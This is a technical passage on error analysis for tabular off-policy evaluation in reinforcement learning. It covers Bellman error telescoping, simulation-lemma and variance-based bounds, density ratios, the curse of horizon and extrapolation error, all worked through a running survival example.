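Multiplying $\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t(P^\pi)^t$ by $I-\gamma P^\pi$ cancels every term except the first, $I$, so the sum is the inverse of $I-\gamma P^\pi$. Each entry of $(P^\pi)^t$ is the probability that the policy, starting from one state-action pair, is at another pair $t$ steps later. The corresponding entry of the inverse is therefore the expected number of visits to the second pair, with a visit after $t$ steps counted as $\gamma^t$. The error in $\hat Q^\pi$ at the starting pair is the sum of the backup errors at all pairs, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to the pair where it occurs.

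In the survival example, the target action receives 5.26 discounted visits, and backups are exact once the process has ended.

The 0.748 is a first-order approximation because it combines the backup error at $Q^\pi$ with the true transitions. The exact errors are asymmetric, with the estimate 0.87 too high for 93 returns to G and 0.65 too low for 87. Averaged over datasets, the estimated value is about 0.11 too high, even though the empirical backup of any fixed function is unbiased.

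### From the Q-function to the policy's value

The same algebra works for any function $f$, whether or not it came from data. Since $Q^\pi=T^\pi Q^\pi$,

$$f-Q^\pi=(f-T^\pi f)+\gamma P^\pi(f-Q^\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f-Q^\pi=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}(f-T^\pi f).$$

Now average both sides over starting states and the policy's first actions. On the left, this gives the difference between $J_f(\pi)$, the value that $f$ would imply for the policy, and the true value. On the right, the average turns the discounted visits into the occupancy divided by $1-\gamma$:

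$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[(f-T^\pi f)(s,a)\big].$$

Jiang and Xie call this Bellman error telescoping. The name fits a second derivation, in which the sum of $\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)-\gamma^{t+1}f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ over all steps of a trajectory collapses to $f(s_0,a_0)$. The plug-in estimate satisfies $\hat T^\pi\hat Q^\pi=\hat Q^\pi$, so its Bellman error equals its backup error. In the survival example, the identity gives $0.526\times(-0.087)/0.1=-0.46$.

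The average on the right is over signed errors, so errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose the policy spends equal time on 100 pairs, and the backup errors there are independent with a standard deviation of 0.142. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.014, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the error in the value has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If all 100 errors had the same sign, the value would typically be off by more than 1.

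A bound that ignores the signs of Bellman errors can be much larger than the actual error in a policy's value. In the earlier example, where every entry of $Q^\pi$ is randomly raised or lowered by 1, a bound based on absolute Bellman errors allows the value to be wrong by 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. The actual error is the average of the random $\pm1$ changes over the starting pairs, which is at most 1 and usually much less.

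Most proofs ignore the signs of the Bellman errors. Jiang and Xie bound the average Bellman error first by the average absolute error and then by the root of the average squared error, because regression on the data controls the squared error. They note that the second step can be surprisingly loose.

### The worst case

Without any information about signs or visits, the evaluator can still use the fact that each row of the inverse adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The largest error in $\hat Q^\pi$ is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest backup error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $r+\gamma V^\pi(s')$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the fixed function $Q^\pi$, with $N$ recorded transitions from every pair and $SA$ pairs, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

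$$\|\hat Q^\pi-Q^\pi\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2SA/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the range of the values, and the other is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which errors accumulate. With 100 transitions and 95% confidence, the bound is 13.6 even for a single pair, which is useless because no value can exceed 10.

The name "simulation lemma" also refers to an older inequality, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it. If the estimated transition distributions under the policy are within $\epsilon_T$ of the true ones in L1 distance, and the estimated rewards are within $\epsilon_R$, then no state's value is wrong by more than

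$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Estimating the chance of returning to G as 0.88 instead of 0.90 gives $\epsilon_T=0.04$ and a bound of 1.8. With the same $\epsilon_T$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 198, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the recursive proof, which adds another $\epsilon_T$ of misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds the probability available.

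Their own proof follows the overlap between the true and estimated state distributions $t$ steps ahead, which is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. The resulting bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

which is 1.5 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 66 at $\gamma=0.99$ for the same $\epsilon_T$. A two-state example attains it exactly: the true process stays forever in a state with reward 1, while the model moves to a state without rewards with probability $\epsilon_T/2$ at each step. For small errors the new bound agrees with the old one, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is correct if the size of the transition error is all that is known.

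However, sampling could never produce the error in that example. If a process never leaves a state, the data contain no exits, so the estimated transitions are exact. Sampling can produce the reverse error, where the true process ends with probability 0.02 on each transition but the data contain no ending. This happens in 13% of datasets with 100 transitions, but in only about 2 in a billion with 1,000. Sampling errors are large only where outcomes vary, which suggests bounding them by variances.

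### Why the variance cannot be large at every step

Let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the standard deviation of $r+\gamma V^\pi(s')$ for one transition from $(s,a)$. Bernstein's inequality bounds each backup error at $Q^\pi$ by a multiple of $\sigma(s,a)/\sqrt N$, plus a term that shrinks faster. If we ignore that term and treat the estimated transitions in the inverse as the true ones, the error in $\hat Q^\pi$ is of order $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\sigma/\sqrt N$. Using the largest possible $\sigma$ at every pair would give the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ again, but no process has that much variance at every step.

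Let $G$ be the return, meaning the discounted sum of rewards in a single run from $(s,a)$, and let $G'$ be the return from the next step onwards. The deviation of $G$ from its mean splits into two parts:

$$G-Q^\pi(s,a)=\big[r+\gamma V^\pi(s')-Q^\pi(s,a)\big]+\gamma\big[G'-V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Given the reward and the next state, the second bracket has mean zero, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. Write $\Sigma^\pi(s,a)$ for the variance of the return. If the policy takes one fixed action in each state, then

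$$\Sigma^\pi=\sigma^2+\gamma^2P^\pi\,\Sigma^\pi.$$

This is a Bellman equation in which $\sigma^2$ replaces the reward and $\gamma^2$ replaces the discount. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) credit the idea to Sobel (1982) and Munos and Moore (1999) in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. If the policy randomizes, its choice of actions adds variance to the return but not to the backup, so the left side can only be larger and the argument below still holds. In the survival example, $\sigma^2=2.02$ and the variance of the return is $2.02/(1-0.81\times0.9)=7.45$.

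The return lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its variance is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Solving the variance equation step by step then gives, from any starting pair,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{2t}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sigma^2(s_t,a_t)\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The crude argument allowed every single step a variance of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and this inequality allows only that much for all the discounted steps together. Two steps remain. The rows of $(1-\gamma)(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$ are probability distributions, so Jensen's inequality bounds the average of $\sigma$ by the root of the average of $\sigma^2$. Replacing the discount $\gamma^2$ with $\gamma$ then costs at most a factor of 2, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* shows. The result is

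$$\big\|(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\sigma\big\|_\infty\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}}=\frac{\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}.$$

Ignoring constants, this reduces the error by a factor of $\sqrt{1/(1-\gamma)}$ and the number of transitions needed for a given accuracy by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ these factors are 10 and 100.

Treating the estimated transitions as true still needs a justification. The variance equation requires the visits and the variances to come from the same process, but each exact identity mixes the true process with the estimated one. Zurek and Chen call the resulting quantity "mismatched". *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* starts from the identity with the true transitions, which uses the variance of the estimated value function $\hat V$. The standard deviation of $\hat V$ is at most that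 of the true value function plus the largest error in $\hat V$. This puts the unknown error on both sides of the inequality, and the proof can solve for it once $N$ exceeds a multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen instead bound the mismatched quantity directly with one Bernstein-type inequality. Their bound on the error in the optimal Q-function is $37\sqrt{\log(16SA/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^3N)}$, with no minimum sample size.

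No estimator can improve on the power of 3/2 over all processes with bounded rewards. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019) proved this for policy evaluation in *Instance-dependent $\ell_\infty$-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, for $\gamma\ge1/2$ and enough samples. Azar and colleagues had given a matching lower bound for estimating the optimal Q-function, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in the 2013 version of the proof. Their replacement covers the related task of finding a near-optimal policy with sample sizes fixed in advance.

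The hard case in the 2012 paper is the survival example with a different ending probability. The process earns 1 per step and ends with probability $(1-\gamma)/(3\gamma)$ at each step, so episodes get longer as the discount approaches 1. The table compares it with the original example, where the ending probability is 0.1 for every discount. The two middle columns give the approximate standard deviation of the estimated value after a million recorded uses of the target action, and the last column gives the crude bound at 95% confidence for a single pair.

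| $\gamma$ | Ends with probability 0.1 | Ends with probability $(1-\gamma)/(3\gamma)$ | Crude bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0075 | 0.0096 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 0.029 | 10 | 1,358 |

In the third column, each step of the discount towards 1 multiplies the error by about 32 ($10^{3/2}$). In the second column, the error levels off near 0.03 because the process rarely lasts long enough for later time steps to matter. A horizon factor computed from the discount alone can therefore greatly overestimate the error for a particular process.

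Pananjady and Wainwright's upper bound uses $(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\sigma$ itself rather than its worst case. In a three-state example, the bound grows only like $1/(1-\gamma)$. They also simulated the hard chain with a reward of $1-(1-\gamma)^\alpha$ in the second state, where the process stays forever. A larger $\alpha$ brings the two states' values closer together, which lowers the variance. The theory predicts an error proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-(1.5-\alpha)}$. Simulations with 10,000 samples per state, averaged over 1,000 trials, agreed well with this prediction for $\alpha=0$, 0.5 and 1.

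The faster-shrinking term in Bernstein's inequality matters when the process rarely reaches a state with an extreme value. Pananjady and Wainwright show that the plug-in estimate can't avoid this term in general. They propose a different empirical Bellman operator, which splits the transitions into groups, averages the next value within each group and takes the median of the averages. This operator is still a contraction, and its error bound depends only on variances. However, over all processes with bounded rewards, their guarantee is worse than the plug-in bound by a factor of $\sqrt{1/(1-\gamma)}$, and they suspect this gap comes from their proof.

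### Stopping after finitely many backups

The identities so far concern the fixed point, which an evaluator approaches by applying $\hat T^\pi$ repeatedly. Let $f_k=\hat T^\pi f_{k-1}$ from some starting guess $f_0$. Each application adds a new backup error and passes on the old error through $\gamma P^\pi$, so after $K$ applications

$$f_K-Q^\pi=\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t(P^\pi)^t\,(\hat T^\pi-T^\pi)f_{K-1-t}\;+\;\gamma^K(P^\pi)^K(f_0-Q^\pi).$$

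Averaging over the policy's starting pairs turns $(P^\pi)^t$ into $d^\pi_t$, the distribution of the state-action pair that the policy reaches after $t$ steps:

$$J_{f_K}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_t}\big[(\hat T^\pi-T^\pi)f_{K-1-t}\big]+\gamma^K\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_K}\big[f_0-Q^\pi\big].$$

The errors enter the sum in reverse order. The last backup's error has weight 1 and is evaluated at the pairs where the policy starts, while the first backup's error has weight $\gamma^{K-1}$ and is evaluated at the pairs the policy reaches after $K-1$ steps. Jiang and Xie prove a version with $f_0=0$ that compares the estimate with the policy's expected reward over the first $K$ steps, so the last term disappears.

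In the survival example with 88 returns and $f_0=0$, ten applications of the empirical operator give 4.34. The total error is $-0.92$, of which $-0.28$ comes from sampling and $-0.64$ from stopping early. After twenty applications, sampling contributes $-0.42$ and stopping early $-0.08$. More applications shrink the error from stopping early, but the sampling error grows toward its limit of $-0.46$.

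Every backup reuses the same 100 transitions, so an overestimate of the chance of returning to G recurs at every step, and the sampling errors add up instead of partly cancelling. If each of 22 backups had 100 new samples of the target action, the errors would be independent and their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.24 instead of 0.75. That would take 2,200 samples, and pooling them into one estimate for every backup would reduce the standard deviation to 0.16.

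Jamieson derives the corresponding sum for processes of fixed length with separate data for each step. The sum has no discount and weights the backup error for each state-action pair at each step by the probability that the policy visits that pair at that step. His derivation treats the estimated transitions as equal to the true ones when passing errors back to earlier steps. The sum becomes exact if the visit probabilities come from the true process and each backup uses the estimated value of the next step.

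## How distribution shift enters: rarely tried and never tried actions

The behaviour policy affects a single backup only through the count $n(s,a)$. For a fixed function and a recorded state-action pair, the only error in the backup is therefore sampling error.

A backup can use values of $f$ at actions missing from the dataset. It cannot use values at unfamiliar states because, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out, the next states come from the dataset. (The last state of a log is an exception if no recorded transition starts there.) If $f$ is wrong at an unfamiliar action, the backup passes the error on to other state-action pairs.

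Distribution shift matters once the evaluator combines the backup errors into a policy value. The size of each error depends on how often the behaviour policy visited that state-action pair, and the error is then weighted by how often the target policy visits it.

### Shift multiplies sampling error

By the telescoping identity, the error in the estimated value is the average backup error under $d^\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. To first order, the errors at $Q^\pi$ can stand in for the errors at the estimate:

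$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,(\hat T^\pi Q^\pi-T^\pi Q^\pi)(s,a).$$

Suppose that the transitions are independent draws. Given the counts, the errors at different pairs are then independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(s,a)/n(s,a)$, where $\sigma^2(s,a)$ is again the variance of $r+\gamma V^\pi(s')$ for one transition. In a large dataset, $n(s,a)$ is close to $n\,d^D(s,a)$. The variance of the estimated value is therefore approximately

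$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2\,\sigma^2(s,a)}{n\,d^D(s,a)}\;=\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w^2\sigma^2\big]}{n\,(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad w=\frac{d^\pi}{d^D}.$$

The numerator equals $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[w\,\sigma^2]$. If the data followed the target policy's occupancy, $w$ would be 1 and the numerator would be the average one-step variance under that occupancy. Distribution shift multiplies each state-action pair's contribution by its density ratio $w$.

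In the survival example, the target action has $w=0.526/0.1=5.26$, which equals the policy's value only by coincidence. The other action contributes nothing because the target policy never takes it. The variance is $0.1\times5.26^2\times2.02/(1{,}000\times0.01)=0.56$, and its square root is the 0.748 from before. If all 1,000 records used the target action, $w$ would be 0.526 and the standard deviation would be 0.237, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ because there would be ten times as many relevant records. With a million records, the two standard deviations would be 0.024 and 0.0075, which differ by the same factor. Shift makes the error larger for a given number of records, but the error still shrinks toward zero as the number of records grows.

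A mismatch between the two distributions can even reduce the standard deviation. A dataset that followed the target policy's occupancy exactly would have 474 of its 1,000 records on steps after the process had ended, and the standard deviation would be 0.33. With the dataset that uses the target action every time, it is 0.237. For a given $n$, the variance is smallest when $d^D$ is proportional to $d^\pi\sigma$, so records are most useful at pairs that the policy visits often and whose outcomes vary. Where outcomes never vary, a single record is enough, whatever the density ratio.

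### What no estimator can beat

The plug-in estimate might be a poor way to use the data, in which case the factor of $w^2$ would be its own fault. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved otherwise for independent transitions and a known starting distribution. Their limit applies to regular estimators, whose limiting error distribution does not change under vanishingly small changes to the process. They estimate $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$ and find that the mean squared error is at least

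$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Big[w^2\,\big(r+\gamma V^\pi(s')-Q^\pi(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

to first order. Given the pair, the expected square is $\sigma^2$, so dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ gives the variance above. Knowing the behaviour policy doesn't lower the limit. If the evaluator also has to estimate the starting distribution, the variance of the policy's value across starting states adds a term.

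Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a count-based estimator reaches the corresponding limit for processes of fixed length whose transitions may differ from step to step. They present the estimator as a form of importance sampling, but it is essentially the plug-in estimate for such a process. The limit goes back to Jiang and Li, whom *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) credits with the first such bound for tabular off-policy evaluation. The 2022 paper extends the bound beyond tables and proves that fitted Q-evaluation reaches it. Fitted Q-evaluation replaces each backup with a regression on the data, which in a table is the same as applying $\hat T^\pi$.

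Reaching the limit can take a lot of data. Yin and Wang require the number of episodes $n$ to exceed $16\log n$ divided by the smallest probability of the behaviour policy visiting any state-action pair at a given step. If that probability is one in a million, this requires more than 300 million episodes. The variance formula applies to large counts and can be badly wrong while some counts are still zero or one.

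An evaluator who knows the behaviour policy can average by state and correct for the choice of action with the known ratio $\pi/\beta$. An estimator by Xie and colleagues (2019) does this, but its mean squared error can be larger than the count-based estimator's by a factor of the horizon. In the survival example, this correction would multiply each use of the target action by 10 and then average over all 1,000 records. If the behaviour policy took the action 110 times instead of the expected 100, the estimated reward would be 1.1, although every recorded reward is 1. The standard deviation of the estimated value is about 2.7, compared with 0.748 for the count-based average. Dividing by the actual count removes the error caused by random variation in how often the behaviour policy chose the action.

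### The same error written as a sum

The telescoping identity also allows a decomposition into two added terms. For any function $f$,

$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[f-T^\pi f]+\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f-T^\pi f]-\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[f-T^\pi f]\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the average Bellman error under the data distribution $d^D$, and the second is the difference between the average Bellman errors under $d^\pi$ and $d^D$. Calling the first "sampling error" and the second "shift error" would suggest that only the first goes away with more data.

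With a table, both do. For the plug-in estimate, the Bellman error at each recorded pair is its backup error, $\varepsilon(s,a)$, so the second term is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^\pi(s,a)-d^D(s,a)\big)\,\varepsilon(s,a).$$

In the survival dataset with 88 returns, $\varepsilon$ is $-0.087$ at the target action and zero at the other. The first term is $-0.087$ and the second is $(0.526-0.1)\times(-0.087)/0.1=-0.37$, for a total error of $-0.46$. The "shift" term accounts for four-fifths of this error, but all of the error comes from observing 88 returns instead of 90. Across datasets of 1,000 records, the two terms have standard deviations of about 0.14 and 0.61. With 100,000 records, these fall to 0.014 and 0.061.

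The second term is at most $\max|\varepsilon|\,\|d^\pi-d^D\|_1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is still a product of shift and backup error. As data grows, it stops shrinking only if $\varepsilon$ does, which happens at state-action pairs with no data or when the evaluator fits a restricted class of functions that cannot represent the backups. The additive form is more informative in those cases. For a table with full coverage, the multiplicative form is better because it shows how much data would compensate for a given shift.

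### Four ways to measure the shift

The simplest summary of the density ratio is its largest value, the concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$. Jiang and Xie use it to convert an error that the evaluator can control on the data into one on the policy's path: the average squared Bellman error under $d^\pi$ is at most $C_\pi$ times the average under $d^D$. For a finite class $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions that meets certain conditions, this gives an error of at most a constant times

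$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The shift again multiplies a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

In the tabular case, the variance argument from the previous section improves the dependence on the horizon. If we replace $w$ by $C_\pi$ in $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[w\sigma^2]$ and apply the bound on the discounted sum of variances, the first-order standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{2C_\pi/(n(1-\gamma)^3)}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the survival example this bound is 3.2, about four times the actual value.

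The largest ratio can exaggerate the problem when it occurs at a pair the policy hardly visits. The second moment $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^2]$ is less sensitive to this. Writing the error as $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,\varepsilon]/(1-\gamma)$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\varepsilon^2]}.$$

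The second moment equals $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[w]$, so it cannot exceed $C_\pi$. Suppose a policy spends 0.1% of its time at a state-action pair that appears in one of every million records, and the data match the policy almost perfectly elsewhere. Then $C_\pi$ is 1,000 but the second moment is about 2. For the survival dataset with 88 returns, the bound is 0.46 with the second moment and 0.63 with $C_\pi$. The 0.46 bound equals the error exactly because both $w$ and $\varepsilon$ are zero at the other action.

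When an evaluator stops after finitely many backups, each backup error has a different function and a different visiting distribution $d^\pi_t$, so the proof has to compare each $d^\pi_t$ with the data separately. Jiang and Xie trace this requirement to work by Munos from 2007. The density ratio is the discounted average of the per-step ratios $d^\pi_t/d^D$, so some per-step ratio is at least as large as $C_\pi$. In the survival example, the per-step ratio starts at 10 and falls by a tenth at each step as more runs end.

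| Measure | What it compares | Survival example |
|---|---|---|
| $C_\pi$ | largest $d^\pi/d^D$ | 5.26 |
| Second moment of $w$ | $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^2]$ | 2.77 |
| Per-step coefficient | largest $d^\pi_t/d^D$ at step $t$ | 10 at $t=0$, 3.5 at $t=10$ |
| Trajectory ratio | product of $\pi/\beta$ over $H$ steps | $10^H$ |

All four leave out the state after the process ends. The dataset has no records from that state, but the evaluator already knows its value is zero.

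### Why whole trajectories are so expensive

The last row of the table covers importance sampling, which weights each recorded trajectory by the product of $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\beta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over all steps. This product is how many times more likely the trajectory is under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. The weighted average of total rewards is unbiased if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy takes. However, if the largest action ratio is $C_{\mathcal A}$, the weight can reach $(C_{\mathcal A})^H$ over $H$ steps, and Jiang and Xie's error bound grows like $\sqrt{(C_{\mathcal A})^H/n}$, where $n$ now counts trajectories. This growth is called the curse of horizon. The bound stays moderate only if $C_{\mathcal A}$ exceeds 1 by no more than about $1/H$, which means the two policies are nearly the same.

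One example has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy picks either action with equal probability, and the target policy always picks the first. Over 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million matches the target policy at every step, and its importance weight is about a million. A thousand trajectories contain around 10,000 uses of each action, which is plenty for a tabular estimate. But there is a 99.9% chance that none of them matches the target policy at every step, in which case importance sampling gives an estimate of 0.

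Kallus and Uehara showed that no estimator can avoid the problem without further assumptions about the process. They computed the efficient limit under three sets of assumptions. If the next state may depend on the whole history, the limit contains squared trajectory ratios. If it depends only on the current state and action but the rules may change from step to step, the limit instead contains the ratios between the two policies' state-action distributions at each step, which usually grow much more slowly. If the rules also stay the same over time, the limit is the one with $w$ from above.

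In the survival example, suppose the data come as complete episodes that start in G. Under the behaviour policy, an episode survives each step with probability $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, so only about 6 in a million are still running after five steps. The trajectory ratio and the ratio between step distributions coincide, because any episode still running must have used the target action every time. Both reach $10^{t+1}$ at step $t$, and the terms in the sum for the limit grow by a factor of $0.81\times10\times0.9=7.29$ per step. The first two limits are therefore infinite, and no regular estimator converges at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ under those assumptions. Under the last assumption, that the rules are fixed, a target action recorded at the first step is as informative about the tenth step as one recorded at the tenth, and the limit is finite.

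The analysis here depends heavily on the assumption that the rules stay fixed. If a hospital's standard of care changed halfway through the records, pooling early and late transitions could produce a small standard error around the wrong value.

### From the distance between policies to counts

Density ratios depend on where the target policy goes, which the evaluator has to estimate. The behaviour policy's action frequencies are easier to observe, and the CQL paper uses them to relate the distance between two policies to sampling error. At each state it defines

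$$D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(\pi,\hat\beta)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\hat\beta(a\mid s)$ is the fraction of records at $s$ that used action $a$. Expanding the product shows that this is the chi-squared divergence between the policies, $\sum_a\pi^2/\hat\beta-1$.

If each backup error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, the error at a state is at most that constant times the target policy's average of $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$. Since $n(s,a)=n(s)\,\hat\beta(a\mid s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of records at the state,

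$$\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sqrt{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\,\big(D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)+1\big)}{n(s)}}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the square of a sum over the $|\mathcal A|$ actions is at most $|\mathcal A|$ times the sum of the squared terms.

At G, the target policy always takes an action that makes up 10% of the samples there, so $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}=1/0.1-1=9$. The bound is $\sqrt{2\times10/1{,}000}=0.141$, and the actual average is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. The bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$ because it counts both actions, although the policy takes only one.

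Kumar and colleagues average this quantity over the states the target policy visits in the estimated process and multiply it by constants for the reward and transition errors. With known rewards, 95% confidence and 88 returns, their bound on the error in the survival policy's value is about 17, although no value can exceed 10. As with their bound on a single backup, the useful part is the form. Divergence and counts appear under one square root, so a large divergence matters less as the state accumulates records.

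$D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ measures only the shift in actions at a given state, while the density ratio also includes the shift in states. The two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^2]=\sum_s d^D(s)\left(\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^D(s)}\right)^2\big(D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s)+1\big),$$

if $\hat\beta$ matches the behaviour policy's true frequencies. At G, this is $0.526^2\times10=2.77$. The state factor can dominate. Imagine a corridor of 20 states where the behaviour policy either steps forward or leaves, with equal probability, and the target policy always steps forward. $D_{\mathrm{CQL}}$ is only 1 at every state, but one episode in about 524,000 reaches the end of the corridor. A table cannot escape the curse of horizon there, because very few records exist to pool.

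### Close policies can still have enormous ratios

Another common measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of $|\pi(a\mid s)-\beta(a\mid s)|$ over actions. Bounding it limits how much probability the two policies place differently, but not the ratio between their probabilities.

In the example with one state and two actions, the total variation distance between the policies is 0.5, but the density ratio never exceeds 2. Now suppose the behaviour policy always takes a familiar action that earns 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while the target policy takes that action 99% of the time and a new action 1% of the time. The distance is only 0.01, but the density ratio at the new action is infinite.

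This infinity can matter a great deal. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target policy has value 100 if the new action works exactly like the familiar one, and $0.99/(1-0.99^2)=49.7$ if the new action earns nothing and ends the process. The policy takes the new action with probability only 0.01, but it can do so at every step, so about half of its value is undetermined.

Guarantees about values learned offline that use total variation distance usually have to include a ratio as well. One theorem in the CQL paper concerns a policy that has moved a small total variation distance from the one its value estimate was built for. The potential overestimate is that distance multiplied by the largest ratio between the learned and behaviour policies' action probabilities. With a ratio of 10, a distance of 0.01 gives a potential overestimate of 0.1.

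### Actions the data never contain

The density ratio grows without limit as an action becomes rarer in the data, but its effect on the error still vanishes as $n$ grows if the action has any chance of appearing. If the action can never appear, the error it causes does not change with $n$. The table shows the survival example for different shares of the target action. The first three rows give the first-order standard deviation of the estimated value, and the last row gives the error itself when the evaluator sets missing entries to 0.

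| Share of target action in data | 1,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.024 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 0.075 |
| never | −5.26 | −5.26 |

A state-action pair missing from a dataset may be one the behaviour policy rarely tries or one it never tries. If the policy rarely tries it, the absence is an extreme form of sampling error. A pair that makes up 0.1% of the data distribution has a 37% chance of being missing from 1,000 records, but only about a 0.005% chance of being missing from 10,000. If the policy never tries it, the absence is a property of the data distribution. Two processes that differ only in what the action does in that state then produce the same distribution of datasets, so no estimator can tell them apart. A zero count looks the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs outside knowledge, such as a record of the rules the behaviour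 policy followed, to know whether collecting more data would help.

Even when coverage fails, the data usually still provide some information. In *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) propose a method that estimates the density ratio directly. Without coverage, the data no longer determine that ratio, so they count only the occupancy that the target policy accumulates before it first takes an uncovered action. If rewards are nonnegative, the resulting value is a lower bound on the true value. The total occupancy counted indicates how much of the policy's behaviour the data cover.

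For the policy that tries a new action 1% of the time, the surviving occupancy is 0.497, and the lower bound is $0.497/0.01=49.7$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rest of the occupancy adds between 0 and 50.3, which again gives the range from 49.7 to 100. The familiar action always has the same outcome, so one record of it determines the lower end, and more records of it would not narrow the range. For the survival policy without any record of its action, the cut comes at the first step and the lower bound is 0, which is correct but uninformative. This also shows an advantage of the earlier convention of setting missing entries to 0: when rewards are nonnegative, the error it introduces can only lower the estimate.

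### What "extrapolation error" includes

Much of the literature calls these problems extrapolation error, a term Fujimoto, Meger and Precup define as the error in value learning that comes from a mismatch between the dataset and the state-action pairs the current policy visits. They attribute it to three causes, which behave quite differently as data accumulate.

The missing-pair problem arises when the dataset has no records at or near a state-action pair, so the pair's estimated value may be arbitrarily bad. More data help only if the behaviour policy sometimes takes the action.

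Their second cause, model bias, is sampling error in the estimated transition probabilities. "Bias" here means the discrepancy within one batch, not an average over possible batches. This error would exist even if the target policy had collected the data.

The paper makes the second cause precise with a recursion for the tabular error. Apart from the sign, the recursion matches the previous section's identity with the true transitions. It does not involve the behaviour policy. If the survival dataset consisted of 1,000 uses of the target action and 891 of them led back to G, the recursion would give an error of 0.22, although every record would be relevant and no action would be missing. The tabular error therefore combines sampling error with the error from missing pairs, so a large value is not by itself evidence of shift. In a deterministic process, the sampling part vanishes, and the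 paper shows that a policy that stays within the recorded pairs has no extrapolation error.

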